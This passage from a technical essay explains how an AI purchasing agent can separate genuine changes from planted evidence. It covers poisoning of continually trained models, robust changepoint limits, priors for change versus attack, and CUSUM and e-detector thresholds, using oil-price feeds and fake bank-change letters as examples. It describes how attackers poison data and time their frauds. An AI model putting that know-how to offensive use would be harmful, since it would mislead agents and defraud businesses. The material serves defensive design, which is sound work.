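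When ε is smaller than about log(n)/L, the boundary is √(log(n)/L), the same order as for honest data. A method can then find smaller changes if the market stays stable for longer between them. When ε is larger, the boundary is √ε, which doesn't depend on L, so longer stable periods no longer help.

A year of ten quotes a day gives n = 3,650 and log(n) ≈ 8.2. If the price always stays stable for at least 100 mornings, L is 1,000 quotes and log(n)/L is about 0.008, far below the ε = 0.1 of one captured feed. log(n)/L falls below 0.1 once L exceeds 82 quotes, or about eight mornings. The unknown constant makes these figures rough, but an agent with a captured feed probably gains little from stable periods longer than a week or two.

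The square root comes from distributions with rare extreme values. Li and Yu's proof contains a simple case, restated here in terms of oil quotes. Suppose every honest quote is 100, and an attacker plants a quote of 200 one time in a hundred. Then the market changes, perhaps because of occasional shortages, so that one honest quote in a hundred is 200 and the honest mean rises to 101. If the attacker now copies the honest distribution, the stream looks exactly as it did before. An agent that correctly learned to ignore the occasional 200 will therefore keep ignoring it after such quotes become honest.

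If the data are normal and the contaminated share is still 1 percent, the attacker could hide a rise of only about 0.25. More generally, Tang and colleagues found that when extreme honest values are very rare, the largest change that contamination can hide is roughly proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. When extreme values are more common, it is of order ε^(1 − 1/v), where v is the highest power of the deviations whose average the designer can bound. If the designer knows only the variance, v = 2, which gives √ε again. A designer who can rule out extreme honest prices can therefore detect smaller changes at the same level of contamination.

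### The barrier at one half

As ε approaches one half, even an enormous jump becomes hard to place. Suppose honest quotes are all 100 before a change and all 1,000 after it, and the attacker always plants the opposite value. With ε = 0.49, the stream is 51 percent quotes of 100 before the change and 49 percent after it. The agent has to notice a difference of two percentage points, however large the jump. From this construction, Li and Yu derived a lower bound on the expected error in locating the change, measured in observations:

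1 / [2e(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)],

where e ≈ 2.718. The bound is about 2 observations at ε = 0.4, about 9 at 0.45, 230 at 0.49 and 23,000 at 0.499. At ten quotes a day, 23,000 quotes take more than six years to arrive.

When half the data is fake, the data alone may not show which half is real. Charikar and colleagues describe a case where the fake data has the same distribution as the real data, but with a shifted mean. For example, if half the quotes for the oil price scatter around 100 and half around 110, either half could be the real one. Charikar and colleagues showed that even when the real data is a minority, an algorithm can still return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In this example the list would be 100 and 110, and the agent would need other information to choose between them.

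### Attacks on a model that keeps training

The same problem arises when an agent learns by updating its model's weights. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied a model that trains on a series of datasets, called tasks, and an attacker who knows the model's current state and can alter some of the tasks. They considered regularisation-based learning, in which the model fits each new task but is penalised for moving away from its previous weights. They asked whether the model's error is sure to approach the lowest possible level as the number of tasks grows.

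Whether the data alone can decide depends on three properties of the attack. An attack is *frequent* if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and *infrequent* if that number stays below a fixed limit. It is *unbounded* if the size of each alteration, measured by its mean square, can grow at least as fast as the number of tasks. It is *shifted* if the average alteration is nonzero, and *non-shifted* if the average is zero.

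| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Does the model converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Yes, with a defence that detects and discards poisoned tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a defence that adjusts the penalty |

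The reason for the first row is easiest to see in Hu and Duan's own proof, where the model has a single weight. Learning then works like the purchasing agent's running estimate: each new value is a weighted average of the old one and the latest observation. Let the attacker add the same amount Δ to every observation. If the estimate starts with an error of e₀, its expected error after T tasks is

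Δ + P · (e₀ − Δ),

where P is the product of all the weights given to the old estimate. If P stays above zero, some of the starting error remains for ever, even without an attack. If P goes to zero, the starting error disappears and the expected error becomes Δ. The learner can't get rid of its own mistake without absorbing the attacker's.

For example, suppose the true price is 100, the agent's first estimate is 90, and the planted evidence adds 10 to each quote. If the agent gives its old estimate a weight of 0.9 at each update, its expected estimate is about 108 after 22 mornings and approaches 110, just as it would with honest quotes from a market at 110.

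Large non-shifted alterations are a problem for a different reason. Averaging T tasks reduces the variance of independent noise by at most a factor of T, so the error never vanishes if the attacker increases the variance in proportion to T. Bounded noise does average out, and a fixed number of poisoned tasks matters less as clean ones accumulate.

The impossibility result is narrower than the table may suggest. It rules out a guarantee, so one bad case is enough to prove it, and Hu and Duan constructed a case in which the attacker poisons every task. The proof therefore doesn't show that an attacker who reaches one task in ten always wins. When the attacker poisons a smaller share of the tasks, the total variation limit is the better guide. Hu and Duan also proved their positive results only for linear models in which the attacker alters nothing but the labels. They proved the faster convergence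 in the last row only for a special case in which conditions stay constant.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that store old examples and train on them again, which Hu and Duan tested only in experiments. One such method, iCaRL, resisted infrequent shifted attacks better than a standard regularisation method because it mixed clean stored examples with each new task, but it did much worse under frequent non-shifted attacks. An agent with written memory and frozen weights is even further from the theorem's setting, but it has the same underlying problem, since no learner can tell real change from planted evidence when both produce identical inputs.

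A seller that controls feeds every morning is making a frequent, bounded and shifted attack, the kind in the first row. The fraudster's single letter is an infrequent attack, for which the table lists guaranteed convergence. That guarantee helps little here because the payments would be gone long before later evidence had diluted the letter.

### What can break the tie

Manski (2003) writes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that "data alone do not suffice" and that every inference also needs assumptions about where the data came from. The agent therefore needs something that the attacker either can't supply at all or lacks the resources to supply.

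One possibility is a tighter limit on the attacker's share. With 90 more honest feeds, as in the earlier example, the seller's four could hide a shift of at most about 1, down from 19. But this calculation fails if the seller also secretly owns half of the new feeds.

Recording which feed each quote came from also helps, because the undecidable cases above depend on planted and honest quotes being mixed together. Over 30 mornings, the average of a single feed varies with a standard deviation of only about 1.8. Six feeds with averages near 100 and four with averages near 125 are then easy to separate, and if the attacker controls fewer than half of the feeds, the six are right. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much this can gain. If each source supplies k observations and a share ε of the sources is malicious, the best achievable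 error is of order

η + ε/√k,

where η measures how much honest sources differ among themselves. With 100 quotes from each source, the attacker's part of the error is ten times smaller than with one. Adding more sources can't improve on this order of error, even if there are infinitely many of them. The guarantee needs far more than ten sources, so for the purchasing agent it shows only what to expect. The term η is also a warning: if honest feeds cover regions with different prices, an attacker can hide within those differences.

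A few observations from a source that the attacker doesn't control can decide between candidate answers when thousands of doubtful ones can't. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified setting. The number of verified observations needed to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m. To choose between 100 and 110, the agent could average ten verified quotes and pick the closer candidate, and it would be wrong about 6 percent of the time. The agent can only pick from the list of candidates, so they have to be accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms returned only rough candidates, which made the final answer rough too.

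The agent can also run a test whose result the attacker can't control. If the market price is really 100, an unconnected wholesaler should accept an order at 102, but if it is 110, the wholesaler will refuse. A seller that controls only the feeds can't make the wholesaler refuse. For the bank account, the agent can ask a person to call the supplier on a number that was on file before the letter came, so that the fraudster can't answer the call.

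Finally, a real change sustains itself, while somebody has to keep up a false one. If the seller's false quotes are offers that other buyers can see, quoting 125 in a market at 100 loses it sales every day. Suppose the deception costs c a day, the agent waits w days before acting on a new price, and the seller then gains g a day for d days until someone finds out. The deception pays only if

g · d > c · (w + d).

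A longer wait raises the right-hand side only if c is more than zero, so waiting does nothing against a seller that can run the feeds for free or a fraudster who pays only postage to send a letter.

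## Setting priors for change and for attack

When the evidence fits a real change and a planted one equally well, the agent can still consider how often each happens. If a supplier changes banks about once in ten years and a fraudster writes about once in a thousand years, a letter with a new account number is almost certainly genuine. If fraudsters write as often as suppliers change banks, the same letter is as likely to be fraudulent as genuine.

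### Three explanations and their odds

New observations can have three explanations: nothing has changed and they are ordinary noise, the world has changed, or the world is the same and someone has planted them. Each explanation has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence arrives, and a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation after the evidence is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. For the last two explanations this gives

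odds of real to planted = (prior of real / prior of planted) × (likelihood if real / likelihood if planted).

If an attacker imitates a real change perfectly, the evidence is equally likely under a real change and an attack. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds between the two stay at their prior value. The evidence can still rule out the possibility that nothing happened, so the agent may become certain that something happened without learning whether it was a real change or an attack.

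Suppose that each of the restaurant chain's suppliers changes its bank account 0.1 times a year on average, and that fraudsters send a false notice in a given supplier's name 0.05 times a year. Almost every notice results from one of these two events, so we can ignore the first explanation. If a notice looks ordinary, the odds that it is genuine are 0.1 to 0.05, or 2 to 1, which means that one such notice in three is a fraud. The share is this high, even though a given supplier is impersonated only once in twenty years, because genuine changes are also rare and the odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates.

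The contents of a notice can change the odds that it is genuine. Suppose one genuine notice in ten demands that the change take effect at once, and half of fraudulent ones do. The demand is then five times as common in fraudulent notices. If the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of a genuine notice, the demand shifts them to 5 to 2 in favour of fraud, a 71 percent chance. Without the demand, the odds are 3.6 to 1 in favour of a genuine notice. But once fraudsters learn to leave the demand out, its absence is almost no evidence either way, and the odds for a notice without it fall to 1.8 to 1. A second notice confirming the first doesn't help either if the fraudster can send that as well.

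### How the Bayesian detector works

New prices arrive every morning, so the agent needs a way to keep updating the odds. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an exact method for the first two explanations, noise and real change. The method keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero. The hazard rate, h, is the prior probability that it resets.

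When a new observation x arrives, the detector calculates how probable x was under each run length, given only the data since that run began. It then updates the probabilities as follows:

growth: P(run length r + 1) ∝ P(r) · p(x | data in the run) · (1 − h)

reset: P(run length 0) ∝ p(x | a new regime) · h

Dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The detector then adds x to the data of each surviving run and waits for the next observation. This reset formula places the change just before x, as Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018) do in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*. Adams and MacKay place it just after x, so their evidence for a change appears one step later. The list of run lengths grows with the data, but the detector can drop those with negligible probability. *Implementing Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*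 (Gundersen, 2020) provides annotated code for normal data with a fixed variance and a changing mean, as in the oil price case.

Each observation is the average of the ten quotes and has a standard deviation of 3.2. The agent has a long record of the market averaging 100. It expects about one shift in 200 mornings, so h = 1/200, and it assumes that the mean after a shift is distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

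One morning the average is 110, which is 28 times as probable under a new regime as under the old one. The prior odds of a change were 1 to 199, so the posterior odds are 28 to 199, a probability of about 12 percent. The agent should still believe that the old price holds.

The next morning the average is 110 again. There is now a 93 percent probability that the market changed yesterday, a 1 percent probability that it changed today, and a 6 percent probability that it hasn't changed. The second morning counts for more than the first because if the market changed yesterday, we would already expect a price near 109, whereas a new regime could have produced almost any price. After a third morning at 110, the probability that nothing has changed is about 0.05 percent. If the average had gone back to 100 on the second morning, the probability of a change would have dropped from 12 percent to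 about 1 percent.

The same three mornings lead to different verdicts under other hazard rates:

| Hazard rate | Probability of a change after one morning at 110 | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 60% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1/200 | 12% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1/2,000 | 1.4% | 60% | 99.5% |

If an agent switches as soon as a change is more likely than not, it will do so on the first morning with the highest hazard and on the second with the other two. By the third morning, the hazard hardly matters. The prior therefore needs the most care when the agent gets few observations, as with a bank account, where it gets only one.

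A low hazard rate also gives little protection against extreme values. If two feeds show 200 one morning, the average rises to 120, and an average that high is about 24 million times as probable under a new regime as under the old one. The detector would declare a change at once with any hazard rate a designer is likely to choose. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, ran the standard detector on the Dow Jones share index from the day of the "Twitter flash crash" in April 2013, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The standard detector found three changes, while a version built to resist outliers found none.

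The detector also lacks the third explanation, an attack, so the seller's four false feeds would give the same figures as a real rise to 110. Suppose the designer adds a separate hazard of 1/2,000 per morning for the start of an attack, and assumes that planted rises look just like real ones. After three mornings at 110, the agent can be almost sure that something has happened. The probability is 91 percent for a real shift and 9 percent for an attack, and it would be the same after three hundred mornings.

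### Estimating the rates from history

The designer estimates a hazard rate by dividing the number of past changes by the number of chances for one to happen. Three lasting price shifts in 600 mornings give a rate of 1/200 per morning. Forty confirmed account changes among 100 suppliers over four years, or 400 supplier-years, give 0.1 per supplier per year. The rate has to match the detector's time step, so an agent that read the same market's feeds every hour instead of every morning would need a much smaller hazard per reading.

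Adams and MacKay set a prior of one change per 250 observations for daily share returns, or about one a year, and one change per 1,000 weeks for deadly coal mine explosions. Rates can differ just as much among the beliefs of one agent, so each class of belief needs its own. A price may shift twice a year, an account number once a decade, and a buying procedure only when the staff decide to change it.

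A class that is too narrow has too little history. To get around this, the designer can start from the rate of the whole class and adjust it using the supplier's own record. For example, the designer could count the class rate of 0.1 as one change in ten years of observation. A supplier that has really changed banks twice in five years then gets (1 + 2)/(10 + 5), or 0.2 a year. Only confirmed changes should enter this count, because otherwise a false letter that the agent accepted would make the next one more believable.

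The hazard can vary with a regime's age. Adams and MacKay define it at each age as the share of regimes lasting at least that long that end at that age. If a supplier issues a new price list every January, the hazard is close to zero for most of the year and close to one in January.

Attack rates are harder to estimate because the record omits unnoticed frauds. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, which includes false payment notices. That total is evidence of a serious threat, but it can't be used to estimate how many false notices a given supplier's customers receive. A clean record doesn't justify a prior of zero. After 400 supplier-years without a known attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.0075 a year, at 95 percent confidence. An ordinary-looking notice would then have up to a 7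 percent chance of being false, assuming fraudsters behave as they did in the past.

### Volatility and noise

Some quantities drift a little every day instead of jumping now and then. For these, the counterpart of the hazard rate is *volatility*, the amount by which the true value tends to move between observations. The learning rate, the weight an estimate gives to the newest observation, depends on both volatility and noise. In the standard formula, which Piray and Daw (2021) use in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*,

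learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s),

where w is the variance that expresses the learner's remaining uncertainty about the true value, v is the volatility and s is the noise, both also as variances. If the oil price drifts with a standard deviation of 1 a day, the learning rate for the average of ten feeds settles at 27 percent. With a single feed, which is noisier, it settles just below 10 percent.

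People adjust their learning in roughly this way. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80 percent of the time, but it switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. Participants gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, and their average learning rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimated the volatility from the same outcomes.

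That experiment changed only the volatility. Piray and Daw point out that a learner who knows neither the volatility nor the noise has a harder problem, because both make observations more variable. The learner can tell them apart by the order of the observations, since volatility makes neighbouring values more alike and noise makes them less alike. Daily averages of 100, 100, 110 and 110 suggest a shift, while the same values in the order 100, 110, 100 and 110 suggest noise, though four days are too few to be sure.

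In simulations, Piray and Daw disabled one half of their model at a time. When the learner couldn't recognise noise, it mistook it for volatility and learned faster as the observations became less reliable. A learner that couldn't recognise volatility mistook real changes for noise, so it learned more slowly just when it needed to catch up. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, found both patterns among 2,532 people who tried to track a hidden moving bird. On average, participants responded correctly to both noise and volatility, but 349 showed the first pattern and 315 the second, compared with 526 who clearly got both right. The rest fell between these groups.

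For the purchasing agent, the first mistake means reacting to every odd quote, and the second means relying on last month's price. An attacker can probably cause either. If the oil seller makes its feeds jump at random for a few weeks, an agent that mistakes noise for volatility will raise its learning rate and follow the next planted rise more quickly. An agent that recognises the noise will lower its learning rate, which helps the seller if the market price is about to fall. The agent estimates both noise and volatility from data the seller can alter, so it is safer for the designer to set limits on the learning rate than to let the agent learn it freely from the feeds.

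### Attackers who choose their moment

Attackers can work out when a change would seem normal and strike then, but all these rates are based on the assumption that attacks arrive by chance.

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, many companies needed new accounts at once. The Record reported that vendors were rushing to email new payment details to their customers, and quoted one executive who called these "the perfect conditions for attackers". SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats, saw a jump in new web addresses containing the bank's initials, though not all of them were scams. It advised companies not to change banking information based on an email alone.

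An agent that raised only its prior for genuine changes would be badly misled. Suppose half of the suppliers at a failed bank send new details within a week. If the prior for attack stays at its usual 0.05 per supplier per year, fraudsters would be expected to imitate about one supplier in a thousand that week, and the odds that an ordinary-looking notice is genuine would be about 500 to 1. If fraudsters actually send letters in the name of one supplier in four, the odds are 2 to 1, no better than in a quiet year. The more readily agents accept notices during a bank failure, the more reason fraudsters have to send them then. A designer who raises the prior for change therefore has to reconsider the prior for attack too.

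One response is to assume that someone will attack whenever an attack could succeed. This is practical for bank accounts. At 0.15 notices per supplier per year, a chain with a hundred suppliers gets about 15 a year, and staff can check each one by phone. It would be unworkable for prices, because the agent would have to distrust every rise. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible. Real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating.

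A designer who doesn't want to go that far can use a range of priors and see whether the decision changes within it. If the rate of false notices is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.2 a year, the chance that an ordinary-looking notice is false lies between 9 and 67 percent. Even 9 percent is too much for a payment that may never come back, so the agent should hold the notice for checking whichever prior in that range is right. For the oil price, an attack hazard between 1/20,000 and 1/1,000 per morning puts the chance that a clear rise is planted between 1 and 17 percent. In this case, the choice of prior may well decide whether the agent places a large order.

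The prior can also depend on what the attacker stands to gain. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender looks at the decision from the attacker's side. The defender doesn't know the attacker's aims, costs or beliefs, so Banks and colleagues have the defender describe each by a probability distribution. A computer then draws many possible attackers from these distributions and finds the best action for each. The share that would attack is the defender's estimate of the probability of an attack. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the same procedure to an organisation's own staff.

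Suppose a false notice has a 20 percent chance of success, and its cost to potential fraudsters, including the risk of getting caught, is spread evenly from zero to $10,000. If a supplier's next invoice is for $5,000, the expected gain is $1,000, which makes the attempt worthwhile for 10 percent of them. If another supplier's invoice is for $40,000, the expected gain is $8,000, and the attempt is worthwhile for 80 percent. The attack rate is this percentage multiplied by the number of potential fraudsters who come across the supplier in a year. The prior for fraud should therefore be about eight times as high for the larger invoice, even if the two suppliers have the same history. By the same reasoning, the oil seller has most to gain from false prices just before the chain places a big order.

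The accuracy of the result depends on the guesses behind it. Banks and colleagues call the distribution over the opponent's actions the hardest quantity to obtain, partly because the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the defender expects of the attacker. They note that people seldom reason beyond two levels in this way outside highly structured games such as chess, so the defender may not need to go much further. The designer can also repeat the calculation with other costs and success rates, which again gives a range of priors.

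In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), the attacker sees the defender's security measures before deciding whether to attack, so the measures change the probability of an attack. If phone checks cut the fraudster's chance of success from 20 percent to 1 percent, the expected gain from the $40,000 invoice falls to $400, and the attempt is worthwhile for only 4 percent of potential fraudsters. The designer can't use this low figure to justify stopping the checks, because without them it would return to 80 percent.

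## Setting the evidence threshold

Priors set the odds before the agent sees any evidence. The designer must also decide how much evidence the agent needs before it acts as if the oil price has changed or pays into a new account.

### A running total

The classic detector for a stream of observations is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. As Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain, it gives each observation x a score, the log-likelihood ratio

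log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

where f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The score is positive if x is more probable after the change. For normal data whose mean rises by one standard deviation, the score is simply x − 0.5, with x measured in standard deviations above the old mean.

Suppose the purchasing agent now feeds its quotes to the detector one at a time instead of averaging them each morning. A quote of 110 is one standard deviation above 100, so it adds 0.5. A quote of 100 subtracts 0.5, and a quote of 105 changes nothing. The detector keeps a running total, puts it back to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold h. Six quotes might go like this:

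| Quote | 103 | 96 | 118 | 109 | 101 | 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.2 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The reset is needed because nobody knows when the change began. Without it, a year of steady prices would drive the total far below zero, and a real rise would first have to make up the deficit. With the reset, the total always equals the highest score for a change across all possible starting points, and the detector needs to store only one number.

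Wang and Xie also show why the threshold limits false alarms. If nothing has changed, the expected value of the likelihood ratio stays at 1, as in a fair bet. The chance that the ratio rises from 1 (a total of zero) to e^h before falling back is therefore at most e^(−h). The detector needs at least e^h such attempts on average to raise a false alarm, and each attempt uses at least one observation, so the average run length is at least e^h. For an average run length of at least 1,000 quotes, or 100 mornings, the designer sets h = log(1,000) ≈ 6.9.

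After a real rise to 110, the scores average +0.5, so the total reaches the threshold after about 14 quotes (6.9/0.5), or about a morning and a half. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so making the run length ten times as long adds fewer than five quotes.

The bound is also conservative. By a standard approximation, the true average run length at h = 6.9 is about 6,400 quotes, and a threshold of 5.1 would give 1,000, with a delay of about 10 quotes. A designer who trusts the model of the data can use the lower threshold.

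Adding up evidence helps most when the change is small. The original rule, which compared each morning's average with a limit of 110, had a run length of nearly 1,300 days. A CUSUM with the same run length (h ≈ 7.6) detects a rise to 110 in about a morning and a half instead of two. It detects a rise to 105 in about 8 mornings, while the original rule takes almost 18 because it uses only the current morning's average.

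### What the optimality proofs cover

CUSUM has an unusually strong theoretical case. As Halme and Koivunen recount, Lorden in 1971 judged detectors by their average delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful observations. He proved that, to a first approximation, no detector can do better than CUSUM as the required run length grows. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure at every run length, if the designer sets h to give that run length.

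Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the designer knows the two distributions exactly. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM is no longer optimal when the assumed distributions are wrong. For example, if a detector is tuned to a price rise of 10 but the price rises by only 3, quotes score −0.2 on average. The total therefore drifts down even after a real change, and at h = 6.9 the alarm takes about 26 mornings.

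The main rival is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM keeps only the best starting point for the change, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. If L is the likelihood ratio of the newest observation, its statistic is

R = (1 + R_previous) · L,

starting from zero, and an alarm at R ≥ A gives an average run length of at least A. Halme and Koivunen simulated both procedures on a shift of half a standard deviation, with the run length fixed at 1,000. CUSUM had the shorter delay in the worst case, which is a change at the very start. For changes that came later, Shiryaev–Roberts was faster. An agent that has watched a market for months is usually in the second position, so the optimality of CUSUM is not a strong reason to prefer it there.

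### Detecting a change without a full model

Oil quotes may not be normally distributed, and the agent rarely knows what the next regime will look like. *E-detectors* keep the guarantee on false alarms under much weaker assumptions. They are built from e-processes. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains an e-process as the money of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. The gambler starts with $1 and can never go below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the expected amount is at most $1 whenever the gambler chooses to stop. Turning $1 into $1,000 is therefore strong evidence that the hypothesis is false.

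In the oil price example, suppose the hypothesis is that the expected value of the next quote is at most 100, whatever the earlier quotes were. One valid bet multiplies the gambler's money by x/100, where x is the quote. A quote of 110 multiplies it by 1.10, and a quote of 95 by 0.95. The bet doesn't require a bell curve, a standard deviation or independence between quotes, as long as prices can't be negative.

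An e-process that started long ago may have lost most of its value by the time the price changes. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) therefore start a new one with one dollar at every quote and add up their values, as Shiryaev–Roberts does with likelihood ratios. After n quotes the gambler has put in n dollars, so if nothing has changed, the expected total is at most n dollars. This means that if the alarm goes off at A dollars, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A quotes.

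The price of assuming less is a longer delay. If g and v are the mean and variance of the logarithm of the betting factor after the change, and the new quotes are independent, Shin and colleagues' bound on the average delay is

log(A)/g + v/g² + 1.

With A = 1,000 and the bet x/100, the bound on the delay after a rise to 110 is about 78 quotes, or nearly eight mornings, compared with 14 quotes for a CUSUM that is given both distributions. If the designer is sure that no honest quote is below 50, the agent can make the bolder bet (x − 50)/50, which lowers the bound to about 43 quotes.

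Shin and colleagues tried the method on the scoring record of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no game is decided by more than 80 points and that a weak team loses by at least one point on average. With a run length of 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

That example still needed a stated description of "weak". *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its detector measures the evidence against every possible unchanging distribution and raises the alarm only when even the best-fitting one fits the data poorly. In a simulation with 500 observations before a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 1,000, the average delay was 17.3 observations. The theoretical benchmark, log(1,000)/0.5, is 13.8,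 so after a long history, not knowing the old average adds only a few observations to the delay. An earlier method for the same problem took 28.5.

### False alarms on average and false alarms ever

A detector with an average run length of 1,000 can still raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises a false alarm on the first observation half of the time, and otherwise at the 2,000th, has an average of about 1,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, showed that e-detectors can't have such frequent early false alarms, because with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/A. With A = 1,000, that is at most 10 percent in the first 100. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) adds limits at fixed times to the run-length requirement, because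 the average alone permits early false alarms.

Even so, a detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. That is acceptable for the oil price, since a mistaken estimate recovers within days. For a belief that the agent can't safely get wrong even once, the designer may prefer to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, for example to one in a thousand.

An e-detector can meet this stricter requirement if the gambler spreads a single dollar over all possible starting points instead of adding a new dollar each time. Later starting points get smaller stakes and so need more evidence. For example, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, give the j-th starting point a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)). With the likelihood ratio as the bet, and ignoring smaller terms, a rise to 110 at the thousandth quote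 then takes about 41 quotes to detect instead of 14, and the delay keeps growing the later the change comes. Other stakes slow this growth, but Saha and Ramdas proved that any detector built to be quick over a long period must have some extra delay, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the period's length.

They also proved that a detector of this kind may never notice an early change if it doesn't know the old distribution. Suppose its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, and the mean rises by one standard deviation after only three observations. By their bound, the detector has at most a 32 percent chance of ever noticing the change, because three quotes at the old price followed by a thousand at the new one look much like a market that was always at the new price. So an agent that has just begun to deal with a supplier needs a baseline from elsewhere.

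### Deriving the threshold from losses

The designer can't judge how likely an alarm is to be right from the run length alone, because that also depends on how often real changes happen. When the hazard rate is small, the odds of a real change against noise are approximately the hazard rate times the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R. With one market shift in 200 mornings, the hazard rate is 1/2,000 per quote. The odds at an alarm threshold of R = 1,000 are then only about 1 to 2, so most such alarms would be false.

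The losses determine what odds the agent needs. Let p be the probability that a change is real. Acting on it wrongly costs W, and holding back when it is real costs D. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) · W < p · D, which means

p / (1 − p) > W / D.

If a payment to a fraudster costs $50,000 and a late payment costs $200, the odds that an account change is genuine must exceed 250 to 1 before the agent accepts it. At the 2 to 1 odds of the ordinary-looking notice in the earlier example, accepting the notice has an expected cost of about $16,700, and holding it about $133. To justify the payment, a check must be at least 125 times as likely to confirm a genuine change as a false one. W should include every payment the agent would make before someone noticed, not just the next invoice.

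For the oil price, the ratio of the two costs is much smaller. If following a false rise costs $1,000 on the next order and missing a real one costs $500, odds of 2 to 1 that the rise is real are enough to follow it. Dividing those odds by the hazard rate of 1/2,000 gives a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 2 × 2,000 = 4,000. If the price really rises to 110, the statistic reaches that threshold after about 17 quotes.

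This calculation assumes the agent decides only once. With prices, each day of waiting does some harm but also brings more quotes. Shiryaev studied a loss equal to the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each step of delay. Halme and Koivunen report his result that, if the hazard rate is constant and both distributions are known, the best rule is still to act when the probability of a change passes a fixed level. For example, a level of 99 percent keeps the probability of a false alarm, meaning one raised before any change, at 1 percent or less.

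The odds in the loss rule have to include the possibility of an attack, which none of these detectors measures. In the earlier example, that possibility capped the odds at 10 to 1, however many quotes arrived. If a large order raises the loss ratio to 20, the agent can never justify the order from the feeds alone, even if the CUSUM total reaches 100.

### One threshold to suspect, another to adopt

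The agent can also check before deciding, which is the main reason to have two thresholds. Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs $20 of staff time and always gives the right answer. Calling is cheaper than ignoring the notice if p · 200 > 20, so p must be above 10 percent. It is cheaper than accepting the notice unchecked if (1 − p) · 50,000 > 20, which holds until the odds reach about 2,500 to 1. The agent should therefore call when the odds are between 1 to 9 and 2,500 to 1. A cheaper check would move these thresholds further apart. If the call cost $200, it would never be worth making, and only the single threshold of 250 to 1 would remain.

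For a stream of prices, the designer can apply two thresholds to the same CUSUM total. At a lower threshold of 4, the agent suspects a real rise to 110 after about 8 quotes, but it also has a false suspicion roughly every 34 mornings. At an upper threshold of 9.2, which has an average run length of at least 1,000 mornings, the agent adopts the new price after about 19 quotes. In the morning or so between the two alarms, it can postpone large orders and ask an unconnected wholesaler for a price. An agent with only the lower threshold would change its price estimate ten times a year for no reason, while one with only the upper threshold would keep placing large orders at the old estimate as evidence against it mounted.

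The rule works only if suspecting a change doesn't alter the stored belief. If a suspected rise already shifts the price estimate, the agent is in effect adopting the change at the lower threshold. The agent's response to suspicion must also do little harm, because an attacker may be able to trigger it at will. For example, if the agent suspends all buying whenever a total reaches 4, a seller who can push the total to 4 can stop it from buying.

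### Monitoring thousands of beliefs

A threshold that suits one belief produces too many false alarms when the agent applies it to a large number of beliefs. If the restaurant chain tracks 2,000 prices, each with an average run length of 1,000 mornings, it gets two false alarms a morning on average.

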